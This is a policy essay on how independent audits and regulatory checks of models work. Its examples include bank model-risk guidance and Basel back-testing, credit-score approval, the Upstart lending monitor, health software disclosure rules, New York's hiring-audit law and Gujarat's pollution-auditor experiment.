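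Repayment records aren't perfect either. During the COVID-19 pandemic, lenders let many borrowers postpone payments, and a 2020 law required lenders to keep reporting most of those borrowers as up to date. A model tested on such records would have looked better than it was. One advantage of an internal team is that it would know which accounts had received this help.

### The Basel back-test

Banks also use models to estimate how much they could lose on the bonds, currencies and other assets they trade. Regulators let some banks use these estimates to set their capital requirements, which gives a bank a reason to prefer a model that makes its trades look safe. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes standards for national regulators to adopt, responded by requiring a comparison of the model's estimates with the bank's actual results. It introduced this method in its *Supervisory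 framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996).

The model produces a figure called value at risk each day. A bank with a one-day value at risk of $10 million at the 99% level expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100. If it loses $12 million one day, that day counts as an exception. A sound model should average 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days.

Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank counts exceptions twice, once using its actual profit or loss and once using the profit or loss it would have made if it had held the previous evening's positions unchanged. The second count removes the effect of trades made during the day, which the model's forecast did not include. The higher count determines the result. A day with missing figures counts as an exception, so a bank cannot lower its count by leaving out data.

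The number of exceptions puts the model in a green, amber (originally yellow) or red zone. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind the zones. This table groups them by zone for a sound model and for three that underestimate losses:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Sound model (99% of days covered) | 98% covered | 97% covered | 95% covered |
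|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| Red | 10 or more | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

The test catches very bad models but often misses slightly bad ones. A model that covers only 98% of days has twice as many exceptions as it should, but it falls in the green zone 44% of the time. Moving the boundary would reduce one kind of error and increase another. If regulators rejected every model with one or more exceptions, they would reject 91.9% of sound models. If they waited for seven exceptions, they would reject only 1.4% of sound models but accept 37.5% of those that cover 97% of days. The Committee decided that no single cut-off would work, so it created an amber zone, where supervisors ask for more information.

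A longer test would be more accurate. If a regulator applied the same statistical rule to 1,000 days, the amber zone would begin at 15 exceptions, and a model with 98% coverage would stay in the green zone only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is about four years, and by then the bank would hold different assets and probably use a different model.

### An automatic penalty

Unlike most of the hospital checks, the back-test has a consequence fixed in advance. The bank multiplies its own modelled estimate of losses in a crisis by at least 1.5 to find the capital it needs. The multiplier rises to 1.70 at five exceptions, 1.76 at six and 2.00 at ten. If the modelled loss is $400 million, six exceptions raise the requirement from $600 million to $704 million. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model.

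The higher multiplier roughly corrects the model's apparent error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If daily results followed a normal distribution, covering 99% of days would take an estimate of 2.326 standard deviations, and covering 98% would take 2.054. The first figure is 1.13 times the second, and multiplying 1.5 by 1.13 gives the higher multiplier of 1.70. The Committee notes that extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies, and says this concern also influenced the penalties.

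However, the penalty applies only to banks with too many exceptions. A bank that greatly overstates its value at risk will have almost none, so it will pass even though its model is inaccurate. In a 2002 study of six large American banks, Berkowitz and O'Brien found that the banks' figures tended to be too cautious, and that their elaborate models forecast losses no better than a simple statistical model of each bank's past profits. The exceptions were often large and close together, during the market turmoil of 1998. This clustering is a problem for the table above, which assumes that each day is independent of the others.

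### Where the profit figure comes from

The trading profit on a government bond is nearly solid outside evidence, because anyone can look up the closing price. Some derivatives trade so rarely that they have no market price, so the bank calculates their value with a pricing model. The Basel rules require both profit figures in the back-test to come from the same pricing models as the bank's reported daily profit. If a loss doesn't show up in a pricing model's valuation, it appears in neither figure, and the back-test records no exception.

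A second test compares each trading desk's daily profit as calculated by the risk model and by the bank's main pricing systems. A desk passes if the two series have a rank correlation above 0.80 and their distributions never differ by more than 0.09. A desk that fails badly must use the regulators' standard formula, which usually requires more capital. The test can show that the risk model omits something important, such as a type of interest rate that affects the desk's profits.

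The test can't show that both sets of prices are wrong, because both come from the bank. Banks may even feed the pricing systems' market data into the risk model for this test, provided they document and justify the change, but they may not feed the risk model's data into the pricing systems. This rule stops banks from using the simpler risk model to correct the records it is supposed to match. The two sets of prices can still share a source, like the tool and the tester in the invented database example.

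### What the 2011 guidance asked for

Trading models have a numerical pass mark, but a large bank may use hundreds of other models to set loan prices, spot money laundering or estimate the value of its buildings. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on all these models. The Federal Reserve numbered its version SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third main federal bank regulator, adopted the guidance in 2017.

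The central idea of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could get a model changed. Under the guidance, challengers needed incentives to find faults, which usually meant separating them from the developers. They also needed enough technical skill to understand the model and enough standing in the bank that managers couldn't ignore them.

Validation had three parts. The team first examined whether the model's design made sense. Once the model was in use, the team monitored whether it still worked as intended and whether customers or markets had changed. It also compared predictions with actual results (outcomes analysis), as the loan table and the Basel back-test do. Developers could do some of this work if someone independent reviewed it. Banks were to review each model at least once a year.

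A validator could complete two of these parts without outside evidence, confirming that a model's equations are sensible and its inputs stable even when its predictions are wrong. Outcomes analysis connects an internal team to ground truth, so the case for such teams is strongest where outcomes are quick and plentiful, as with credit cards. It is weakest where outcomes are rare, as for a bank that lends to 40 shipping companies and may go years without a default.

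### JPMorgan's trading loss

An internal review failed at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, less than a year after the guidance came out. In January 2012 the unit that invested the bank's spare cash was exceeding its limit on value at risk. The unit introduced a new model that cut the reported figure roughly in half, and its positions kept growing. It lost more than $6 billion that year.

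JPMorgan's model review group, which was separate from the unit, had approved the new model. The bank's own investigation, published in January 2013, found that the group had required only limited back-testing and had not analysed the results well enough. The group also hadn't looked closely at how the unit ran the model, which involved copying data by hand between spreadsheets.

One of the spreadsheets measured how much a price had moved by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new values, when it should have used their average. A rise from 100 to 110, for example, is 9.5% of the average, 105, but only 4.8% of the sum, 210. The mistake halved the measured volatility and so lowered the value at risk.

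This case is a serious objection to the claim that an internal team checks best because it sees everything. The reviewers could have seen the spreadsheet, which an outsider probably couldn't have, but they approved the model under pressure from a unit that wanted a lower number quickly. The case also supports checking models against outcomes, since a longer comparison with actual losses might have exposed the problem, whoever made it.

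### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Requires incentives, competence and influence | Requires expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and influence |
| Outcomes analysis | A core part of validation | Still a core part |
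| Separate validation team | Expected as a general rule | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its use and how often it changes |
| Banks covered | No size threshold | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies write that the quality of validation depends on the "rigor and effectiveness of the review" rather than on how a bank organises its risk staff. This is partly right, because a skilled colleague who reruns the model and finds the mistake is more useful than a separate department that signs forms, and at JPMorgan the separate group didn't prevent the loss. But an examiner can check in an afternoon whether validators report to the head of lending, while judging the rigour of their work may take weeks. The agencies' standard will also make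 it easier for banks to defend a weak arrangement as adequate.

The new guidance also lets a bank use a model before anyone has validated it if there is an urgent business need, provided the bank gives more attention to the model's limitations and adds controls, such as a cap on its use. The 2012 episode is a reason for caution about this exception, since the unit would no doubt have claimed an urgent need.

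The biggest change may be SR 26-2's statement that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, but by then the damage may have occurred. SR 11-7 was also issued as guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule, according to an opinion article in American Banker. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and challenge their AI.

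The agencies cite fifteen years of supervisory experience, feedback from banks and advances in modelling as reasons for the revision. Banks had long complained about the cost of treating minor models like major ones, and under the new text they need to do little more than list and monitor a model they consider immaterial. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. Regulation B's four conditions remain binding, so lenders are still legally required to revalidate credit scores that use age.

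Like SR 11-7, the new guidance tells banks to consider their models together as well as one at a time, because several models can rely on the same data or assumptions and fail simultaneously. An internal team is well placed to find these common-cause failures because it can see the bank's other models, which a third party testing a single product cannot.

### Models a bank buys

An internal team has full access to a model only if the firm built it. SR 26-2 acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code, data and methods, but still asks banks to understand how a bought model works and to compare its results with outcomes. A bank that buys a credit score is in a similar position to the University of Michigan's hospital, which could test Epic's sepsis model only by comparing its scores with what happened to the patients.

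The bank has one advantage over the hospital, because lenders can agree on a simple definition of default, such as 90 days without a payment, while doctors disagree about the definition of sepsis. The bank can therefore learn a good deal about a bought score without seeing how it is calculated. It will find it harder to learn why a score has stopped working or whether the vendor has changed it.

### Generative AI and the OCC's framework

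SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, such as customer service chatbots, and agentic AI, which acts on its own. It calls both "novel and rapidly evolving" and tells banks to rely on their general risk management. In May 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said banks were doing so, according to Quartz (2026).

These systems are hard to check against outcomes. A credit score makes one kind of prediction, which later proves right or wrong. An assistant that summarises loan applications might leave out a debt in one summary and misread an income in another, and it may give different answers to the same question. A validator would have to compare a sample of summaries with the original documents, and with payslips or tax records if the documents might be wrong.

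On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess AI systems. The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for all AI, following an executive order of that autumn. It groups 16 components under six headings. The last, assurance, covers evidence that controls continue to work, including testing, documentation, suppliers, and internal audit and independent challenge.

The framework ties the strictness of checking to the damage a system could do. The OCC points out that a simple rule-following program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This approach fills a gap in SR 26-2, whose definition of a model excludes software that only follows fixed rules. Uses with serious consequences may need more independent validation, more human oversight and tighter limits on what the system can do alone.

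According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how important the use is. Banks may also need to adapt their methods for systems that give varying answers or that a supplier updates continuously. The framework suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. That is good advice, since a payments agent that is right 99.9% of the time could still send one very large sum to the wrong account.

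Despite its length, the framework sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Nearly every suggestion says what a bank "may" do. The OCC also disclosed that it prepared the document with the help of AI, and that a person reviewed and approved it. As of December 2026, the three agencies' guidance on internal challenge does not cover the newest systems, and the examiners' framework that does cover them contains no definite requirements for banks.

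### Mortgage scores tested by the companies that bear the loss

In American mortgage lending, companies outside the firm that develops a credit score can check it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-controlled companies, buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against default. For about two decades they required lenders to supply Classic FICO, a set of older credit scores from the company FICO, for each borrower. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lose money if a score predicts badly, so they have the same motive as a bank to test it, without the developer's reasons to overstate its accuracy.

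A 2018 law required their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), to set rules for approving new scores. Under the law, the companies must consider a score's integrity, reliability and accuracy, its record of predicting behaviour such as default, and whether its use is consistent with running the two companies safely (FHFA, 2019). Developers respond to a call for applications. The companies check that each application is complete, assess the score, largely by testing it on mortgages they have bought, and then consider its effects on the business.

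One strength of this test is that the companies hold payment records for tens of millions of loans, far more than any one lender, and the developers of the scores don't control those records. Another is that it checks the score against mortgage defaults, which are exactly what the score is supposed to predict, whereas a developer might prefer to report how well its score predicts missed credit-card payments. The main limitation is that most of the companies' records are for borrowers whom an older score had helped to select.

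In October 2022 FHFA announced that FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 had passed. It described both as more accurate than Classic FICO but did not publish figures showing by how much, so lenders and investors could not easily judge whether the change was worth its cost. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac later released VantageScore results for millions of past loans, which let outsiders compare scores with defaults. FICO and VantageScore have each published analyses that favour their own product.

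The three big credit bureaus own VantageScore and supply the credit records from which both VantageScore and FICO calculate scores. FHFA first proposed to exclude developers with such ties, but it dropped the exclusion from the final rule after critics argued that it would leave FICO without a serious competitor. The ties matter less for accuracy than for price and competition, because an error in a bureau's records would affect both scores.

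Lenders could not use VantageScore 4.0 for loans they sell to the two companies until July 2025, seven years after the law. Before that, they had to rely on scores that FICO had developed from borrowers of the 1990s and early 2000s, which is hard to call a "reasonable preceding period". A bank's internal team could have replaced such a model much sooner, partly because it wouldn't have had to change the systems of thousands of lenders and investors.

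### The Upstart monitor

The other outside check concerned a lender's own model. Upstart, an American company, uses machine learning to decide who should get a personal loan and at what price. Its model considers more than a thousand variables, which have included an applicant's education. In 2019 the CFPB published results that Upstart had supplied, comparing its model with a more traditional one. The Upstart model approved 27% more applicants, at interest rates 16% lower on average.

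In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, tested Upstart from outside by requesting quotes for imaginary applicants who were identical except for where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. The test was simple and cheap, and it could show that education affected the price. Because it covered only a few invented applicants, it could not show how the model treated real applicants as a group.

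Upstart disputed the campaign group's conclusions, but that December it made an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let an outsider examine its model. The three chose the law firm Relman Colfax as the independent monitor, and the firm published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

The monitor had much better access than the campaigners, and used Upstart's data on real applicants to compare approval rates and prices between groups. Analysts look more closely when the ratio of two groups' approval rates is well below 1. If a model approves 30% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, for example, the ratio is 0.75. The monitor found a gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants that was large enough to matter, but no such problem with prices.

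Even this comparison lacked a firm reference standard, because Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking personal loan applicants about their race. The analysis had to estimate race from names and addresses, using census data. Such estimates are reasonably good for large groups but often wrong for individuals, and these errors usually make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

The monitor then looked for a version of the model that would narrow the gap and still predict defaults about as well, and believed it had found one. Upstart disagreed and declined to adopt it, and the final report recorded an impasse.

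The monitor and Upstart disagreed about what "about as well" means. Measured accuracy varies somewhat with the sample of loans. Suppose the existing model has an AUC of 0.720, the alternative has 0.717, and either figure could shift by 0.005 in a test on other borrowers. The monitor would treat the two models as equally accurate because the difference is within that range. A lender can reply that the best estimate is still a small loss of accuracy, which would cost a significant amount over billions of dollars of loans. Upstart's business also depends on persuading banks that its model predicts better than others.

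More data could show how large the loss of accuracy is, but not how much accuracy a lender should give up to approve more Black applicants who would repay. That is a value judgement, like the 10% threshold for ovarian surgery. The monitor made the choice public. An internal team might have found the same alternative model, but the public would probably never have heard of it.

The monitor also had less power than a good internal team, because it could recommend a change but not require one. Its argument now has less support in federal law. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published that April, states that the act does not make lenders liable for neutral policies merely because they have unequal effects. The CFPB also removed from its commentary a warning that neutral factors in a credit score could face a legal challenge on those grounds. A lender that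 finds a fairer and equally accurate model can still adopt it, but has less reason to fear a federal lawsuit if it doesn't.

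## The case against compulsory outside checks

Software companies and senior US officials are among those who oppose laws requiring outside checks, though few people object when a hospital or a bank chooses to have its software checked. Opponents argue that the cost falls hardest on small firms, that people wait longer for useful tools, and that large companies end up writing the test. They also say that much of the resulting paperwork is reassuring but uninformative.

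These arguments gained support among US federal regulators in 2026. In April, bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the looser SR 26-2, and in October the health department decided to drop its main disclosure rule for medical AI.

### Cost and delay

Part of the cost of any compulsory check is the same for a small firm as for a large one. In December 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies medical record software, proposed cutting its requirements. According to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026), the cuts would save developers more than 1.4 million hours of compliance work in the first year, or about 4,000 hours each, which is roughly the work of two full-time employees. That is a tenth of the working time at a company with 20 staff, but only 0.1% at a company with 2,000.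 The average is a rough guide, since large developers certify more products. Most of the proposed cuts also had nothing to do with AI.

The evidence on delay is better. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to seek US approval for a new kind of high-risk medical device waited 7.2 months longer than the companies that followed it. Stern estimated that such a delay cost at least 7% of the total cost of bringing the device to market, and found that small firms were less likely to go first. But approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and they fell once the FDA published clear guidelines. Much of the delay therefore seems to come from companies not knowing what the test will be, and regulators can fix that without abolishing the test.

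Delay can also harm patients. Suppose a sound tool saves 100 lives a year and a bad one causes 100 deaths a year. A compulsory check takes six months and always tells them apart. Without it, doctors would take two years to notice a bad tool and stop using it.

| Share of tools that are bad | Lives lost per check by delaying sound tools | Lives saved per check by stopping bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 20 |
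| 20% | 40 | 40 |
| 30% | 35 | 60 |

The case for checking a tool before use depends on how common bad tools are and how quickly users would notice them without a check. Sceptics tend to think that bad tools are rare and that users would notice them quickly. The Epic Sepsis Model is a counterexample to the second claim, because about three years passed between its release and the Michigan study.

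Some tools also change too often for testing before use to be very informative. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article, calls full validation before deployment "nearly impossible" for fraud detectors and generative AI that vendors update continuously. It adds that going without a model is also risky, because criminals use AI to attack banks without waiting for it to be validated. This is a good argument against requiring banks to finish testing a defence before they use it, but a weak one against checking it afterwards. A bank can compare a fraud detector's results with confirmed frauds every week, much as the FAA measures altimeters on aircraft already in service.

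### The label on medical software

ONC's earlier rule, known as HTI-1, was a mild form of compulsion. From January 2025, certified record software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to show users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes, including who had built and funded it, what data it was trained on and how well it worked. The developer also had to describe any external validation, including the setting, the patients and the party that ran the test. A developer with no external validation could say that the information was not available.

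HTI-1 let hospitals find out whether anyone had tested an algorithm, but it didn't require testing. According to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, the aim was to let clinicians judge whether an algorithm was valid, fair and safe. Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% of them had it in 2021.

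ONC (2025) proposed dropping these requirements in HTI-5. Developers had told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time or training to use the information. ONC knew of no public evidence that anyone had opened a source attribute, or that the rule had led a hospital to remove a bad algorithm or test one on its own patients. When it issued the rule, HTI-1, the agency had forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone, but it now concluded that those benefits were not appearing.

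The developers also complained that HTI-1 was unfair because it covered companies that sell certified record systems but not the many other companies that sell AI to hospitals. They called this "simply unacceptable". ONC admitted that it has no power over those other companies.

The fairness complaint is hard to answer. The evidence on use is weaker than it sounds, because the disclosures had existed for less than a year when ONC wrote, and public evidence would be lacking anyway if nobody had studied the question. Record software usually logs what is opened, so the developers could probably have counted how often users opened the disclosures. But ONC relied on reports from the developers, who wanted the rule removed. As a further reason, ONC cited a 2025 presidential order to remove barriers to American AI.

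One fact from the hospital studies does fit ONC's account. Eight months after the disclosures began, more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model instead of the more accurate newer one.

Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the label, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog essay critical of the change. Some argued that the label's main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, not doctors on night shifts. Those staff needed the label and could later use it to compare what the vendor had promised with what the tool did. That seems right, and ONC's claim that no administrator had been shown to use the label only partly answers this argument.

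ONC finalized a narrower rule than it had proposed. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS proposes changes to the health IT certification program* (2026). The final rule removes 14, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged, Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. It still drops the AI disclosures and the risk-management requirement. HTI-1 remains in force until the change takes effect, which will be on 28 December 2026 according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by its audit office, GAO.

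The health department estimates the savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion. This is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7% (108.1 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,544). At 3%, the same savings would be worth $3.6 billion, so the annual figure is more informative. Because that figure covers every change in the rule, it can't be read as the cost of the AI label.

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), predicts that lower barriers to entry will bring more competition. Established companies asked for the change, which fits this argument a little awkwardly. The EHR Association (2026), the trade body for makers of health record software, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations. These incumbents felt that they were carrying a burden their rivals had escaped, whereas sceptics usually warn that incumbents like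 compulsory checks because the checks keep rivals out.

### The fear of a cartel

The warning about incumbents applies better to the proposed health AI assurance laboratories. In 2024 Republican members of Congress objected that the large companies in the Coalition for Health AI, which backed the plan, could judge the products of smaller competitors. In autumn 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the health department, told Politico that the department did not support the coalition, and officials said they feared a cartel that would shut out start-ups.

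A laboratory run by a hospital system that also sells AI would learn a lot about its rivals' products and could choose test cases that suit its own. Even without deliberate bias, test cases from its own patients and scanners would tend to favor software built on data from the same sources. The coalition's plan to make laboratories disclose their ties would have revealed this problem but not removed it.

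However, this objection is about who runs the test. NIST, the US standards agency, has for years tested face-recognition software on images that developers never see, and it charges them nothing. Its 2019 report on differences between demographic groups covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, many of them small. The health department could in principle run or pay for something similar. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the health sector asked the department for support in evaluating AI tools, so there seems to be demand for some kind of help.

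### What the FDA leaves to clinicians

ONC based the final rule partly on the view that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. But the FDA oversees only some decision-support tools. A 2016 law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it does not analyse images or signals, advises a health professional, and lets that person independently review the basis of the advice instead of relying mainly on the software.

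In 2022 the FDA read these conditions strictly and treated most software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. It revised the guidance in January 2026, saying it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the change as a way to remove needless regulation and encourage innovation. Software for urgent decisions remains more likely to count as a device, because a clinician in a hurry can't review the basis for its recommendations.

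The exemption relies on the clinician to check the software's output. This works for a tool that recommends a drug and cites the guideline it followed, since a doctor can read the guideline. It works much less well for a readmission score calculated from 80 variables. A doctor can see the inputs but can't tell from one patient whether a score of 30% is right, and would need to know how often patients with that score were readmitted. The FDA advises developers who want their software to stay exempt to describe the data and validation behind it, so developers may keep doing some of what HTI-1 required out of self-interest.

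Nonalgorithmic points out that the rule against discrimination is the only federal requirement left for tools outside the FDA's reach. That rule requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to find and reduce discrimination by the tools they use, but it doesn't cover a tool's accuracy for patients in general.

### Hiring audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is a good example for sceptics who call compulsory audits empty. Under the law, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants must have the tool independently audited every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

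The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and divides each group's rate by the highest. The result is called the impact ratio. The monitor made the same kind of comparison for Upstart's loan approvals. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

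These figures can also hide a problem, because the city lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. In this invented example, two employers share an audit:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 2,700 of 9,000 (30%) | 2,565 of 9,000 (28.5%) | 0.95 |
| Small employer | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 0.50 |
| Pooled audit | 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) | 2,715 of 10,000 (27.2%) | 0.91 |

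The small employer can post the pooled 0.91. The audit does not show whether the people the tool rejected could have done the job. Although the auditor is independent of the employer, most of the evidence is the tool's own outputs.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 students look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Outsiders can't tell whether the 95% of employers with no audit on their websites broke the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, a phrase the city's rules define narrowly. If a recruiter gives the software's score no more weight than the applicant's CV, the employer can conclude that the law doesn't apply. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the employers used a covered tool, but only 10% if 180 did. The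 researchers called this "null compliance", because the absence of an audit doesn't show whether an employer complied.

Nearly all the audits that researchers found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but an employer with a bad result also has a strong incentive to decide that its tool is exempt. Posting the result would give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500, though each day of use can count as a separate violation.

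In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported on how the city had enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that software screened them. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, most of their calls did not reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

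Most of this failure comes from how the city wrote and enforced the law. Local Law 144 let employers decide whether it applied to them, and only they had the facts. A laboratory can't exempt itself from outside checks, nor can an airline flying at FL350 exempt itself from height monitoring. The low number of audits is therefore weak evidence of what outside audits can do when a regulator decides who needs one.

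Sceptics can fairly reply that companies lobby over every such law, and that New York City narrowed the definitions in Local Law 144 after employers and vendors objected to earlier drafts. Anyone who wants compulsory audits should expect a similar law, and should weigh the costs against what Local Law 144 achieved instead of what an ideal law would achieve. Better enforcement wouldn't have fixed the audit itself, which would still have been a table of selection rates.

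### What supporters of compulsion reply

Supporters of compulsory checks reply mainly that voluntary checks miss the places that need them most. The 2024 hospital survey supports this, since independent hospitals were much less likely than those in larger systems to have checked most of their models. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts now that the government won't demand them. A large health system can do that, but a 25-bed hospital will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

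Compulsory records can also reveal problems that a vendor would rather not publicise. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide in advance whether to pay for certain treatments. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit show that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months, over problems including late decisions and apparently wrong denials. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them.

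The software passes doubtful requests to a clinician, who has to make any denial, so that gap is not an error rate. The clinicians' decisions are also a second opinion and don't prove that the patients needed the treatment. But the count matters because the vendors earn part of their pay from the money that denials save. Medicare didn't publish the compliance demands, and the public learned of them only because the group sued.

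Neither supporters nor opponents of compulsory checks have measured much. The $3 billion benefit that ONC attributed to HTI-1 was a forecast, and so are the savings it now expects from HTI-5. Nobody appears to have published a study of what Local Law 144 costs employers or whether it changed whom they hire. Even for medical laboratories, which have had decades of compulsory testing, Peterson and colleagues found no clear proof in 2008 that errors on patients' samples had fallen.

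A 2002 US law required public companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an outside auditor confirm the result, but it let companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares delay complying. In a 2010 paper in the *Journal of Finance*, Peter Iliev compared similar companies on either side of that threshold. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but the costs reduced the market value of small firms overall.

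Researchers could make the same comparison for hiring tools, since Local Law 144 applies in New York City but not in neighboring New Jersey. However, they would have very little data, with only 18 audits among 391 employers.

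## How independent the checker must be

Under New York's hiring law, employers choose and pay the auditors who examine their software, and an auditor who reports a problem may lose the client. Auditors would have organisational independence if someone else chose and paid them, but they also need technical independence to avoid missing the same faults that the system misses. Researchers have mostly tested these two kinds of independence separately.

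### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence on organisational independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court order has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each plant hired and paid a certified firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in the plant's smoke and waste water, and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

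*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

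The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
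4. In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. The results for airborne particles show how unreliable the old audits were:

| Plants under the old system | Auditors' readings | Surprise checks |
|---|---|---|
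| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules and not from attracting more honest firms.

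About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. A few very dirty plants account for much of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them.

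The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. There is some separate evidence that the accuracy bonus mattered, because it started a year after the other changes and reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped when the bonus began. But the researchers had no randomly chosen group of plants without the bonus for comparison.

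### What carries over to software

Software audits have the same conflict of interest. A company that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one, and auditors who want repeat business have a reason to become known for leniency. Random rechecks could also work here. A regulator could give a second auditor a random fifth of the test cases and compare the two sets of results.

Other features of the experiment are harder to copy. Two auditors may honestly disagree about whether a company manages its AI risks well, while two people measuring the same chimney can expect similar numbers. Rechecks therefore suit audits that count errors better than audits that give an overall opinion. Random assignment also needs plenty of qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but few organisations can audit the most advanced AI systems.

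Penalties matter too. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten, so plants had good reason to fear an honest report. Employers in New York have much less to fear from the hiring law. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries.

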